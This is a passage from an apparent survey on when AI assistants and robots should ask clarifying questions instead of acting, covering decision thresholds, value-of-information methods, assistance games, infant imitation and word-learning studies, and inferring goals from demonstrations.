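Horvitz applied this reasoning to a single possible goal, such as wanting to schedule a meeting. There are four outcomes, since the user has the goal or doesn't, and the program acts or doesn't. As the probability of the goal rises, acting becomes more attractive and doing nothing less so. The two are equally good at a threshold probability:

p* = loss from an unwanted action / (loss from an unwanted action + loss from failing to act when wanted)

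For the robot throwing things away, p* is 200 / (200 + 10), or about 95.2%, so being 95% sure was not quite enough.

Adding the option of asking usually splits p* into two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. For example, suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wants it and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. The program should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%. If the user is busy and the value of asking drops to 0.6, the range for asking shrinks to between 40% and 60%. If the value of asking is below 0.5, asking is never the best option.

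Horvitz expected the thresholds to change with the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting, but it is less of a nuisance on a large screen. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling assistant, came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

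### Estimates from a language model

LookOut considered one kind of goal, and its initial training used about 1,000 emails. A general assistant has to consider many goals, often without suitable training data. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead let a language model estimate the probabilities.

The model assigns a probability to each candidate intent and proposes several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. For each question, it predicts how a person with each intent would answer. It then adds each possible answer to the conversation and re-estimates the probabilities. The method uses these estimates to calculate how much each question would improve the final action, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive, and otherwise acts.

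Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash in four domains. The agent had to guess one of 100 animals, diagnose one of 15 diseases, recommend a flight, or shop online from an incomplete request. Only the flight task resembled learning from demonstrations, since the agent saw which flights the user had chosen in five earlier rounds. In that task, GPT-4.1 earned as much reward when it asked an average of 1.5 questions as when it always asked four.

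Dong and colleagues compared their method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They report that their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The largest gain was 1.36 points (5.01 against 3.65), for Gemini on a combined score for animals and diseases, with a penalty of 0.05 points per question. The figures in the appendix imply that this score adds up ten animal games and one diagnosis, for a maximum of 20. The appendix also gives a smaller lead for the same model, task and penalty, 4.05 against 3.79.

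The method did worse than the best alternative at the highest question costs, by 0.90 points at a cost of 0.10 and 0.96 points at 0.20. The best policy at 0.20 was to ask nothing, but the method still asked questions.

One pair of games, in which a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, illustrates the effect of stakes. An agent that stopped asking at 90% confidence wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. The value-of-information method asked thirteen questions and correctly diagnosed constipation. In the animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions, at 55% confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The agent with the 90% threshold asked nine more questions to reach the same answer.

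These calculations depend on the model's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. A model's uncorrected confidence can be much less accurate. When Ding and colleagues asked a model how sure it was of its answers to factual questions, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. A correction fitted to other questions reduced the gap to 3 points. Fitting a similar correction for intent would require many cases in which someone knows what the user wanted.

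### Assistance games

The methods above treat asking and acting as separate steps. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016).

The assistant does well only if it serves the person's actual goal, so it has reason to learn that goal from anything the person does. It needs no special rule for asking, because it can weigh the drawbacks and effects of a question as it would those of any other action. It can also act on the parts of the goal it is sure about. In the mug case, the robot might shelve the mug and watch what the person does about the book.

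Finding the best behaviour in such a game is very hard because the assistant has to plan for every goal the person might have and everything they might do next. Most earlier studies considered about ten goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues used a task in the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible structures, where only the player sees the plan of the house. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

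PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced an assistant that built almost nothing, apparently because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block the player wants at each position and what the player will do next. During training, the algorithm uses these predictions to search possible futures and choose an action.

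With a simulated player, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It couldn't ask questions in words, but it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

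This approach also needs a good model of how people behave. Simulated players that pursued the goal almost perfectly were poor predictors of real players. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by training a model on 18 recorded sessions with five people and combining it with planning. In a building game, a wrong prediction usually means a few misplaced blocks.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

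An agent can't learn by trial and error if a single mistake may be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a new situation in each round and can either act or ask a mentor. The mentor answers each query by demonstrating what they would do in that situation. Plaut and colleagues measure success by the chance of getting through every round without irreparable harm. Small risks add up, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding such harm over 1,000 rounds.

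The aim is for the agent to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose the situations fall into many groups, and the right action in one group gives no clue about the others. An agent that rarely asks gets no help with most groups and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and over enough rounds a catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would never have caused one.

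Under two further assumptions, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The first is that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The second is that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones.

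An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything else. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee of avoiding catastrophe to cover reward as well. In their example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, but a mentor may know. They prove that the agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while its rate of asking for help falls to zero.

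The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. The limit on questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million rounds allow about 32,000 questions if n is 1, but over 500,000 if n is 10. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and the researchers don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. Both papers compare the agent with its mentor, so the guarantees mean little if the mentor is careless.

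### Wrong answers, missing goals and uncertain costs

The value of 8 in the mug case assumed that the person always names the right goal. Suppose instead that they name the wrong goal one time in ten, choosing either of the other two with equal probability. The robot then acts correctly 90% of the time, for an average of 8, and the value of the answer falls from 8 to 6. The question is still worth asking if it costs 1.

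Trusting a fallible answer completely is riskier when mistakes do more harm. If the robot throwing things away acts on every answer, and one in ten is wrong, it averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Acting on its first guess without asking would average −0.5. With Bayes' rule, it acts only when the answer confirms its guess and otherwise stands still, which averages about 7.6. It could also ask again after a surprising answer. A robot can therefore still benefit from asking if it accounts for how often people make mistakes. Experiments have measured such errors among users of programming tools.

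People may also leave out information the agent needs. Tang and colleagues had 19 people answer a planning agent's questions over 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An agent tested only on the simulated user could learn to treat the lack of a correction as approval.

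Sometimes the person doesn't know what they want. They may never have thought about where the book should go, and an answer they make up on the spot may not match what they would prefer once they saw the shelf. If the book is easy to move back, the robot might do better to put it on the shelf and let the person react. If the action is irreversible, the robot may have to wait until the person has decided.

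The robot's list of goals may also be incomplete. Suppose the person wants breakable things on the shelf, which isn't on the list. They tell the robot to shelve the mug and leave the book, so A rises to 1 and the robot calculates that further questions have no value. The next day it leaves a glass vase on the table. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because a goal with a prior of 0 always has a posterior of 0.

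One response is to keep adding goals. In the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a language model proposes candidate goals and can revise the list after each answer. In household planning tests with a simulated user, the method satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask questions in that task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The language model can still overlook the true goal. The algorithms by Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem because they need no list of goals and ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar. If the robot had handled only mugs and books, it would probably ask about a glass vase.

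The cost of asking is hard to measure, and Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the cost of interrupting someone, the time they need to answer, and the delay to the task. They study several agents that share one person's attention, so one agent's question can delay another. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while the person answers and because an answer can become less useful as the work proceeds.

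An agent may also be able to search for the answer instead of asking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in old records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 25%, the second with 17% if the first failed, and the third with 10% if both failed. As searches keep failing, asking becomes the better option at some point. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating searches and questions reduced average costs by 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. They assumed that every answer was correct and that the agents knew the probabilities.

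Users can also decide how much effort to spend. LookOut's users could set its utilities, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) examines how to train assistants to work within the effort that users choose. A rough estimate of a question's cost is often enough. With the mug and the book on the table, the robot should ask for the person's goal whether the question costs 0.5 or 5, because the answer is worth 8. If a wrong action is easily undone, the answer is worth only 0.8, so a small error in estimating a cost near 0.8 could change the decision.

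## Experiments on what people and language models infer from a few examples

The value of a question depends on how likely each goal is, and the probabilities in the mug case were arbitrary. Psychologists have measured what people infer from a few examples, and more recently researchers have given language models similar tests.

### The lamp and the blanket

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult who switched on a light-box by touching it with their forehead. A week later about two-thirds of the infants did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. None of the infants who hadn't seen the demonstration touched the box with their foreheads.

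*Beyond rational imitation*, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, describes a 2002 follow-up in which Gergely, Bekkering and Király varied whether the adult's hands were free. In one group they were, and in the other she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. The infants copied the head touch in 69% of cases when her hands were free and in 21% when they were occupied. All 27 infants also touched the lamp with their hands.

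The adult made the same movement in both groups, but her options differed. An adult holding a blanket has no better option than using her head, but one who only wants light and has both hands free would be unlikely to use it, so there may be something special about using the head. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants take the adult's constraints into account when deciding what to copy, and called this rational imitation. If they were right, infants already reason about what else a person could have done, as the robot did when the red book was on the table.

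*Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) suggests a simpler explanation, that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket distracts infants from the head touch. The researchers repeated the two original conditions and found similar rates of copying, 71% when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. For a third group, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up and kicked a ball to the infant because her hands were busy. These infants had even more evidence that she couldn't use her hands, so the theory of rational imitation predicts little copying. But 73% of them copied her, presumably because they had got used to the blanket. The reverse test, in which the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table as a distraction, was less clear. In that group 53% copied, which wasn't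 significantly different from the rate in either original condition. Each group had only 14 or 15 infants.

Paulus and colleagues proposed that posture explains the difference. Infants put their hands on the table when they lean forward, so they may find it easier to copy an adult who does the same. The main evidence is that infants copied most often when the adult's hands rested on the table, even if each hand held a ball (summarised in Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*). Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that these results have other explanations. Posture also can't explain why infants who were used to the blanket copied an adult whose hands were holding it.

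Király and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2002 experiment, came to doubt its interpretation because it was unfalsifiable. If infants copied the head touch, researchers could say the infants had inferred a hidden reason for it, and if not, that the infants had seen there was no such reason. Király and colleagues proposed instead that infants treat an action as something to learn when an adult addresses them, for example by making eye contact and calling their name.

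They tested this with 69 infants. When the adult addressed the infant, 65% copied the head touch if her hands were free and 24% if they were occupied. Other infants watched from a play area about two metres away while an adult who never looked at them did the same thing. Whether her hands were free made no significant difference in this group. Of these 35 infants, 13 copied the head touch, compared with 15 of the 34 whom the adult had addressed. So being addressed mainly affected which demonstrations infants copied, and had little effect on how often they copied overall.

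Of the 28 infants who copied the action, only 3 first touched the lamp with their forehead. The others used their mouth, nose or cheek, or just brought their head close to the lamp. This suggests that they had inferred a goal such as "touch the lamp with your head". In a second experiment, the adult addressed the infant but stopped two centimetres short of the lamp, which stayed dark. Far fewer infants copied this action, so being addressed wasn't enough without a visible result.

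Heimann and colleagues found no effect of the blanket. They tested 63 infants in a laboratory, at home or at day care, and 46% copied the head touch whether the adult's hands were visible or covered. A sample this size would probably have revealed a difference of nearly 50 percentage points, as in the original experiment. But the adult didn't shiver or say that she was cold, so the infants may not have understood why she was holding the blanket. Infants can learn an odd action from a brief demonstration, but it is still uncertain whether they infer why the adult chose it.

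### Three Dalmatians

Children face a similar problem when they learn words. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, imagine a child who hears the word "dog" as a Dalmatian runs by. The word could refer to Dalmatians, dogs, animals, spotted things, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Even two-year-olds usually guess well, partly because they find some meanings more plausible than others. Xu and Tenenbaum cite an experiment in which two-year-olds preferred to apply a new name to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour, size or texture. This fits the robot's assumption that "mugs" is more likely than "red things", although a preference about names may not carry over to household goals.

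This preference doesn't help the child choose between Dalmatians, dogs and animals, because each category contains the one before it. No number of Dalmatians can rule out "dogs". Xu and Tenenbaum propose that people compare the probabilities of the possible meanings instead of only eliminating those that don't fit. If a speaker picks examples at random from the category they have in mind, each member has a probability of 1/size of being picked. A small category therefore makes each of its members a more likely example:

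posterior ∝ prior × (1/size)^n

Here n is the number of examples and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must be divided by their sum to give probabilities. This rule is called the size principle. The table below applies it to three categories, with made-up sizes and priors, when every example is a Dalmatian.

| Category | Members | Prior | After one example | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
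| Dalmatians | 10 | 0.2 | 47% | 74% | 90% |
| Dogs | 30 | 0.6 | 47% | 25% | 10% |
| Animals | 90 | 0.2 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

After one example, the meanings "Dalmatians" and "dogs" are tied, because 0.2/10 and 0.6/30 are both 0.02. Each further Dalmatian triples the odds in favour of "Dalmatians", because there are three times as many dogs as Dalmatians. If the word meant "dogs", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

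Xu and Tenenbaum found that when adults and children saw one Dalmatian with a new name, they extended the name to all kinds of dogs, but after three Dalmatians they extended it only to other Dalmatians. Spencer, Perone and colleagues challenged Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation in 2011. They argued that seeing three similar objects side by side draws attention to what they have in common, which makes the shared details easier to remember. When they showed the objects one at a time, for a second each, people generalised more broadly after three examples than after one.

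Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 online experiments on 600 people to explain the conflict. Participants saw one or three objects with a made-up name, such as "wug", and picked out all the other wugs from 24 pictures. Lewis and Frank reproduced both the original effect and the reversal. The results depended on the order of the trials rather than on whether the objects appeared together. People who saw the single examples first generalised more narrowly from three examples than from one, even when the objects appeared one at a time. If they saw the sets of three first, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed.

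Lewis and Frank's explanation is that people who had already seen three green peppers interpreted a later green pepper in light of the earlier trial rather than as the only example, even when the name was different. A person who shows a robot one red mug may likewise assume that the robot remembers what they did with other objects the day before.

The participants in these 12 experiments came from an online labour market, so the results don't settle how young children learn. *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) disputes the Bayesian account for that age group and examines the role of children's prior knowledge.

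### Teaching or just tidying

The size principle depends on how the speaker chooses examples. If someone names whichever toys are nearest, three Dalmatians show only that Dalmatians were nearby. Any category that contains them has a likelihood of 1, so the probabilities stay at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. According to Lewis and Frank, people in earlier experiments narrowed their guesses only when an informative teacher had chosen the examples.

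The same distinction applies to demonstrations. On a literal reading, the person was just doing the task, and the robot happened to see it. On a pedagogic reading, they chose the demonstration to show the robot what they want. Suppose the person could have shown the robot one of four objects, a red mug, a blue mug, a red book or a blue book, and chose the red mug. The robot's beliefs then depend on why it thinks they chose it:

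| Why the person moved the red mug | A. Mugs | B. Red things | C. Clear the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was the only object on the table | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| They picked at random from the objects their goal covers | 71% | 12% | 18% |
| They were trying to teach their goal | 81% | 8% | 11% |

The second row applies the size principle, since goals A and B each cover two of the four objects and goal C covers all four. The third row assumes that the teacher predicts what a literal learner would conclude from each object, and more often picks objects that point the learner to the right goal. A teacher with goal A could show the red mug, which would leave the learner 60% sure of A, or the blue mug, which would leave the learner 67% sure. A teacher who chooses in proportion to these numbers shows the red mug 47% of the time. A teacher with goal B would show it only 29% of the time, because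 the red book rules out goal A. A teacher with goal C would show it 13% of the time, because the blue book would fully reveal the goal. Multiplying each of these three percentages by the goal's prior and dividing by the sum of the products gives the third row.

A robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught becomes too confident about the person's goal. In the earlier calculation for the blue mug and the red book, the right action scored 10 and a wrong one −10. Suppose asking about the person's goal subtracts 5. If the person was only tidying, the answer adds 8 to the robot's expected score before that deduction, so the robot should ask, which gives it 10 − 5 = 5 on average. But a robot that assumes it is being taught is 81% sure of goal A and calculates that the answer would add only 3.8. It moves the mug without asking and scores 2 on average, which is 3 less than if it had asked.

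The opposite mistake, assuming the person was only tidying when they were teaching, loses 1.2, because the robot asks and gets 5 when it could have moved the mug and got 6.2. A larger penalty for asking can reverse which mistake is worse. With a penalty of 7, wrongly assuming teaching loses 1 and wrongly assuming tidying loses 3.2. If the penalty is small enough, the robot asks under either assumption, so a wrong assumption loses nothing.

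People may also read too much into a demonstration. Király and colleagues describe research on overimitation, in which children copy every step of a demonstration, including steps that do nothing. In one study by Kenward, preschoolers copied actions they had already found to be unnecessary, because they thought those actions were the proper way to do the task. Copying unnecessary steps isn't always a mistake. Children find it easier to eat with their hands, but in many cultures adults expect them to use cutlery. The demonstration alone often doesn't show whether an unnecessary step is part of what the person wants.

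### Two rules that fit equally well

The word-learning experiments have no correct answer, since "wug" has no real meaning, but the sentence-labelling tasks in AmbiBench, a 2022 benchmark by Tamkin and colleagues, do. Each sentence has two features that could determine its label. The researchers also gave language models the version with two labelled sentences, using 720 prompts that named the relevant feature and 720 that didn't. When the prompt named the feature, the largest models trained on human feedback came close to people's nearly perfect scores, while most of the other models did poorly.

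In another test, people and models labeled up to 20 sentences, seeing the correct label after each guess. Tamkin and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian oracle, a program that guesses at random while both features fit the labels and answers perfectly once only one fits. If the two features vary independently, each labeled sentence after the first has a 50% chance of ruling one out, so only about 3% of tasks would still be ambiguous after six sentences.

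The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the people, but both people and models fell well short of the oracle. Part of the gap is probably because the oracle starts with a list of the possible features, while people and models had to come up with them. A robot may have the same difficulty with the red mug if it doesn't include colour among the features that could matter.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) studied which rule a model prefers when two rules fit the same examples. In one test, they gave two versions of GPT-3 a set of 16 labelled reviews. Positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0, so the label could depend on either the opinion or the subject. They then tested the models on reviews where the two rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant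 reviews.

Both models generally sorted reviews by opinion rather than by subject, length or the presence of a word such as "food". They differed on questions about pairs of texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The original GPT-3 tended to use superficial features, such as whether the two texts shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions used the meaning. Neither model had a clear preference when the labels could depend on either the toxicity of a comment or another feature. A model's prior therefore depends on its training and on the kind of task, and a user who wants the less obvious rule may not get it.

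Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less obvious rule. Without help, the instruction-trained model followed that rule in 30.5% of the cases where the rules disagreed. An instruction describing the rule raised the rate to 54.7%, and label words that hinted at it, such as "short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1, raised the rate to 54.9%. Adding an explanation to each example had the largest effect, raising the rate to 64.3%. Examples that ruled out the other rule raised the rate to only 51.6%, although a perfect reasoner should have been able to identify the intended rule from them. Where the model's preference was strongest, it kept sorting reviews by opinion even when the instructions and examples pointed to punctuation.

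These were early models, and their successors are much better at following instructions. The method is still useful because it tests a model on new cases where the candidate rules disagree. Cases where the rules agree can't show which one the model has learned.

### Rules for coloured grids

Researchers have compared people with more recent models on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. This is programming by example with pictures, except that the solver doesn't have to write down the program.

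Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 of these puzzles to 260 people and allowed three attempts at each. People solved about 90% of the puzzles in supervised sessions and 80% online. They often made the same mistakes. In one puzzle about completing a rotating pattern, 54 people drew the correct grid on their first attempt, but more drew one of three particular wrong grids. Random guesses would rarely match, so people probably shared a preference for certain wrong rules.

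LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to work out those rules. They started with a program for the correct rule and had a language model suggest small changes that might explain a particular wrong answer. They ran each changed program and kept it only if it produced exactly the grid the person had drawn. The programs they kept explained 49% of the wrong answers they studied, which came from a dataset of more than 1,700 people.

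The resulting programs were often simpler than the correct ones, and on the 400 training puzzles they were 19.1% shorter on average. The method itself favours shorter programs, so LeGris and colleagues also used it to look for programs that produced the correct answer. Those were only 5.2% shorter. The more complex the correct rule was, the more people's apparent rules simplified it. In one puzzle, every shape should turn blue except the least common one, which should turn red. The most common mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

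About 21% of the wrong answers that LeGris and colleagues could explain came from rules that fit some of the examples but not all. Only 1.7% came from underdetermination, where a rule fit every example but still gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The other 77% or so came from rules that fit none of the examples. On the training puzzles, the partly correct rules fit the first examples on the screen more than twice as often as the last ones, which suggests that people found a rule that worked and stopped checking. Someone who makes this mistake can correct it by checking the remaining examples, and needs to ask a question only if the rule fits all of them.

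The researchers' own inference is uncertain in the same way. They typically found two different programs that gave the same wrong answer, and the person may have had neither in mind. They also searched only near the correct program, so they would miss a completely different idea.

LeGris and colleagues applied the method to two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort. The last column shows how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than those for correct ones.

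| Model | Accuracy | Extra shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% |

People averaged 59.9% on their first attempt. The models also oversimplified, but less when they were more accurate. Rules that fit every example accounted for 6.7% of Qwen's explained mistakes and 3.0% of GPT-OSS's at low effort. This makes sense because more reasoning can help a model notice that a rule fails on the third example, but it can't provide evidence that the examples don't contain. The most capable models now solve nearly all of these puzzles, which shows that their preferences usually match those of the puzzle designers. A household goal may be much less predictable than a puzzle designed to have one sensible answer.

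People and models also had trouble with different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. The models were more likely than people to add arithmetic that the rule didn't need. A demonstration that is clear to people may therefore not be clear to a model.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule either. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained small image-processing models only on ARC data, with no language. For each new puzzle, a model trains for about another minute on the puzzle's examples and on flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of them. A combination of these models solved 60.4% of the puzzles, about the same as the average person, without stating a rule. The score doesn't show whether the models use rules like those people would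 describe.

The comparison programs in the study by LeGris and colleagues also show that there is more than one way to reach a correct answer. Some of the shorter programs may be equivalent to the original, while others may be different rules that give the same output on one grid. Further test grids where the rules give different outputs could distinguish them, as positive restaurant reviews did for GPT-3.

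### Guessing without a chance to ask

None of these experiments let the learner ask what the person meant. AmbiBench requires the model to answer X or Y, and Si and colleagues recorded whichever of two labels the model rated more likely. A score of 50% on ambiguous sentences could mean that the model recognised that both rules fit, or that it was confidently wrong half the time. The word-learning task is slightly more informative because people can choose as many pictures as they like. But someone who selects every dog may be sure the word means "dog" or may be including everything that seems possible. Researchers need different benchmarks to find out whether models ask when they can.

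The ARC experiments come closest, because people learn whether their answer is correct before they try again, which works like a label query. Ahn and colleagues report that, in an earlier large study of the training puzzles, average accuracy rose from 59.9% after one attempt to 72.6% after two and 76.2% after three. Learning only that an answer was wrong therefore helped, though some people may have just corrected a slip. But people had to submit an answer to get this feedback, and a wrong grid did no damage, so the results can't show whether they would have asked first if a mistake had meant throwing away the wrong object.

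## Experiments with machines that act on one demonstration

The infants, word learners and puzzle solvers could do little harm with a wrong guess. A robot that has watched someone tidy a table has to act on its guess in a room it hasn't seen before, and an office agent may edit someone's files based on its guess. Researchers have built both kinds of machine and measured how often they do what the person wanted.

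### Goals as programs

In Rational Inverse Reasoning, Zandonati and colleagues write goals as short Python programs. The system combines a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, with a planner that works out how a robot arm could carry out a given task.

Each program takes a description of a scene and returns a task for it. The task can include goals, their order, and conditions that must hold along the way, such as keeping a mug upright. For example, one program returns the task of putting all the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. For a scene with a spatula and a brush, the task has two steps. With other utensils the task is different, so the robot plans new movements instead of repeating the ones it saw.

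The search for the right program has four steps:

1. The vision-language model looks at the demonstration and proposes several programs.
2. The planner scores each program by how sensible the person's behaviour would have been if that program were their goal.
3. The model receives the scores, with reasons for the low ones, and proposes improved programs. The second and third steps then repeat, usually for three rounds in total.
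4. The robot runs the program with the highest score in the new scene.

In one tidying task, an early program put the utensils in a cup and then the other items in a bowl. It scored 0, because the person had filled the bowl first. A program with the right order scored 0.08, and a revised version that also required the utensils to stand upright scored 0.12. The model's reasons for suggesting this requirement were partly common sense and partly a higher expected score.

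### How the planner scores a goal

The score approximates the likelihood in Bayes' rule. A person with a given goal first chooses a plan, such as picking up the mug and placing it on a coaster, and then chooses the exact movements:

P(movements | goal) = sum over plans of P(plan | goal) × P(movements | plan, goal)

Both probabilities follow the same pattern as Jeon and colleagues' formula for error-prone choices, so options with better scores are exponentially more likely. A movement's score depends mainly on its length, and shorter movements score better. A plan's score depends on how many easy ways there are to carry it out, so a plan that works only with one particular grasp scores worse than one that works with many. The planner estimates these scores from a sample of plans and movements because it can't list them all.

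The first probability requires the planner to consider what else the person could have done. A detour is evidence of an extra goal only if a more direct plan was available. In one simulated demonstration, a blue box moves out of the top-right corner and a red circle takes its place. The box was in the way, so the planner can explain the move without assuming that the person cares about blue boxes.

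The second probability is higher for specific goals that fit the movement, for the same reason as in the size principle. Suppose a person sets a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. If a tenth of the sensible ways to put a mug down leave it on the coaster, and a fifth of those keep it upright, then the movement is 50 times as likely under the full goal as under the goal of just putting the mug down. The planner estimates each fraction in turn by sampling movements for the looser goal and checking how many also satisfy the stricter one.

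This preference can also go wrong. If the handle happened to point left, a goal that required it to point left would also score well. The main protection is that the vision-language model is unlikely to propose such a goal. The system can also favour shorter programs.

The planner gives a score of 0 to any goal that the person didn't achieve. If someone holds a mug over the coaster and then puts it elsewhere, the system can't infer that they wanted it on the coaster. It can still handle a demonstration in which the person puts the mug in the wrong place and then corrects the mistake. When the person left the red book behind, the earlier formula still gave "clear the table" a probability of 0.06, but this system would rule that goal out.

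The planner also can't tell the three goals in the mug case apart when the red mug is alone on the table. Any preference among them has to come from the vision-language model's proposals or from the length of the programs. The planner is more useful for deciding whether the order of the steps mattered or whether the person meant to keep something upright.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

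Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 simulated tasks in which coloured shapes move around a tabletop. In 25 of them, the main difficulty is working out which objects should go where. The other ten add conditions, counting or sequences, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes otherwise. The researchers ran each inferred program in new scenes with different objects and layouts. For comparison, they had the same vision-language model revise its own programs without the planner's scores.

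| Simulated tasks | Demonstrations | Success with the planner's scores | Success without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 spatial tasks | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| 25 spatial tasks | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| 10 tasks with added logic | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

Two further demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate on spatial tasks when the model was used with the planner, but made little difference when it was used alone. This is probably because goals that produce the same task in one scene often produce different tasks in another, so the planner can reject the goals that don't fit all the demonstrations.

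The researchers also asked 24 people to watch the videos and describe each task in words, first after one demonstration and then after three. They excluded one person who had misunderstood the survey. People identified the goal more often than the system did from the same number of demonstrations, but they were far from perfect. The system did better with three demonstrations than people did with one. Its five best guesses included the right goal as often as people's single guess was right. The comparison measures only whether the goal was identified correctly, because people didn't have to carry out the task.

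A low score after one demonstration doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning, because someone can choose a reasonable explanation and still be wrong. The survey's instructions list ten possible explanations for the video of the red circle, including moving all red objects, all circles or all warm-coloured objects to the corner.

The robot experiments used four longer tasks:

- sorting coloured blocks into matching bowls and putting the other blocks in a separate container
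- putting fruit in a bowl and then utensils upright in a cup
- putting utensils upright in a cup and then cans in a cardboard box
- stacking blocks in rainbow order.

A person demonstrated each task by controlling the arm through a virtual-reality headset, which took two to four minutes. The system recovered the right goal in three of the four tasks, whether it had one demonstration or three. Its plans succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. The extra demonstrations improved details of the programs, such as which objects they selected, even where they didn't change whether a program was judged right or wrong overall. Some failures happened because the planner couldn't find a way to carry out a correct program in a cluttered scene.

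These percentages are for plans in digital reconstructions of the scenes. On the physical arm, missed and dropped grasps caused further failures.

Without the planner's scores, the system recovered none of the four goals, yet its plans still succeeded in 10% of scenes after three demonstrations. Zandonati and colleagues attribute these successes to coincidence. A robot that wrongly infers that it should move every red object will succeed in a scene where the only red object is the one the person wants moved.

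### The goals that the robot discards

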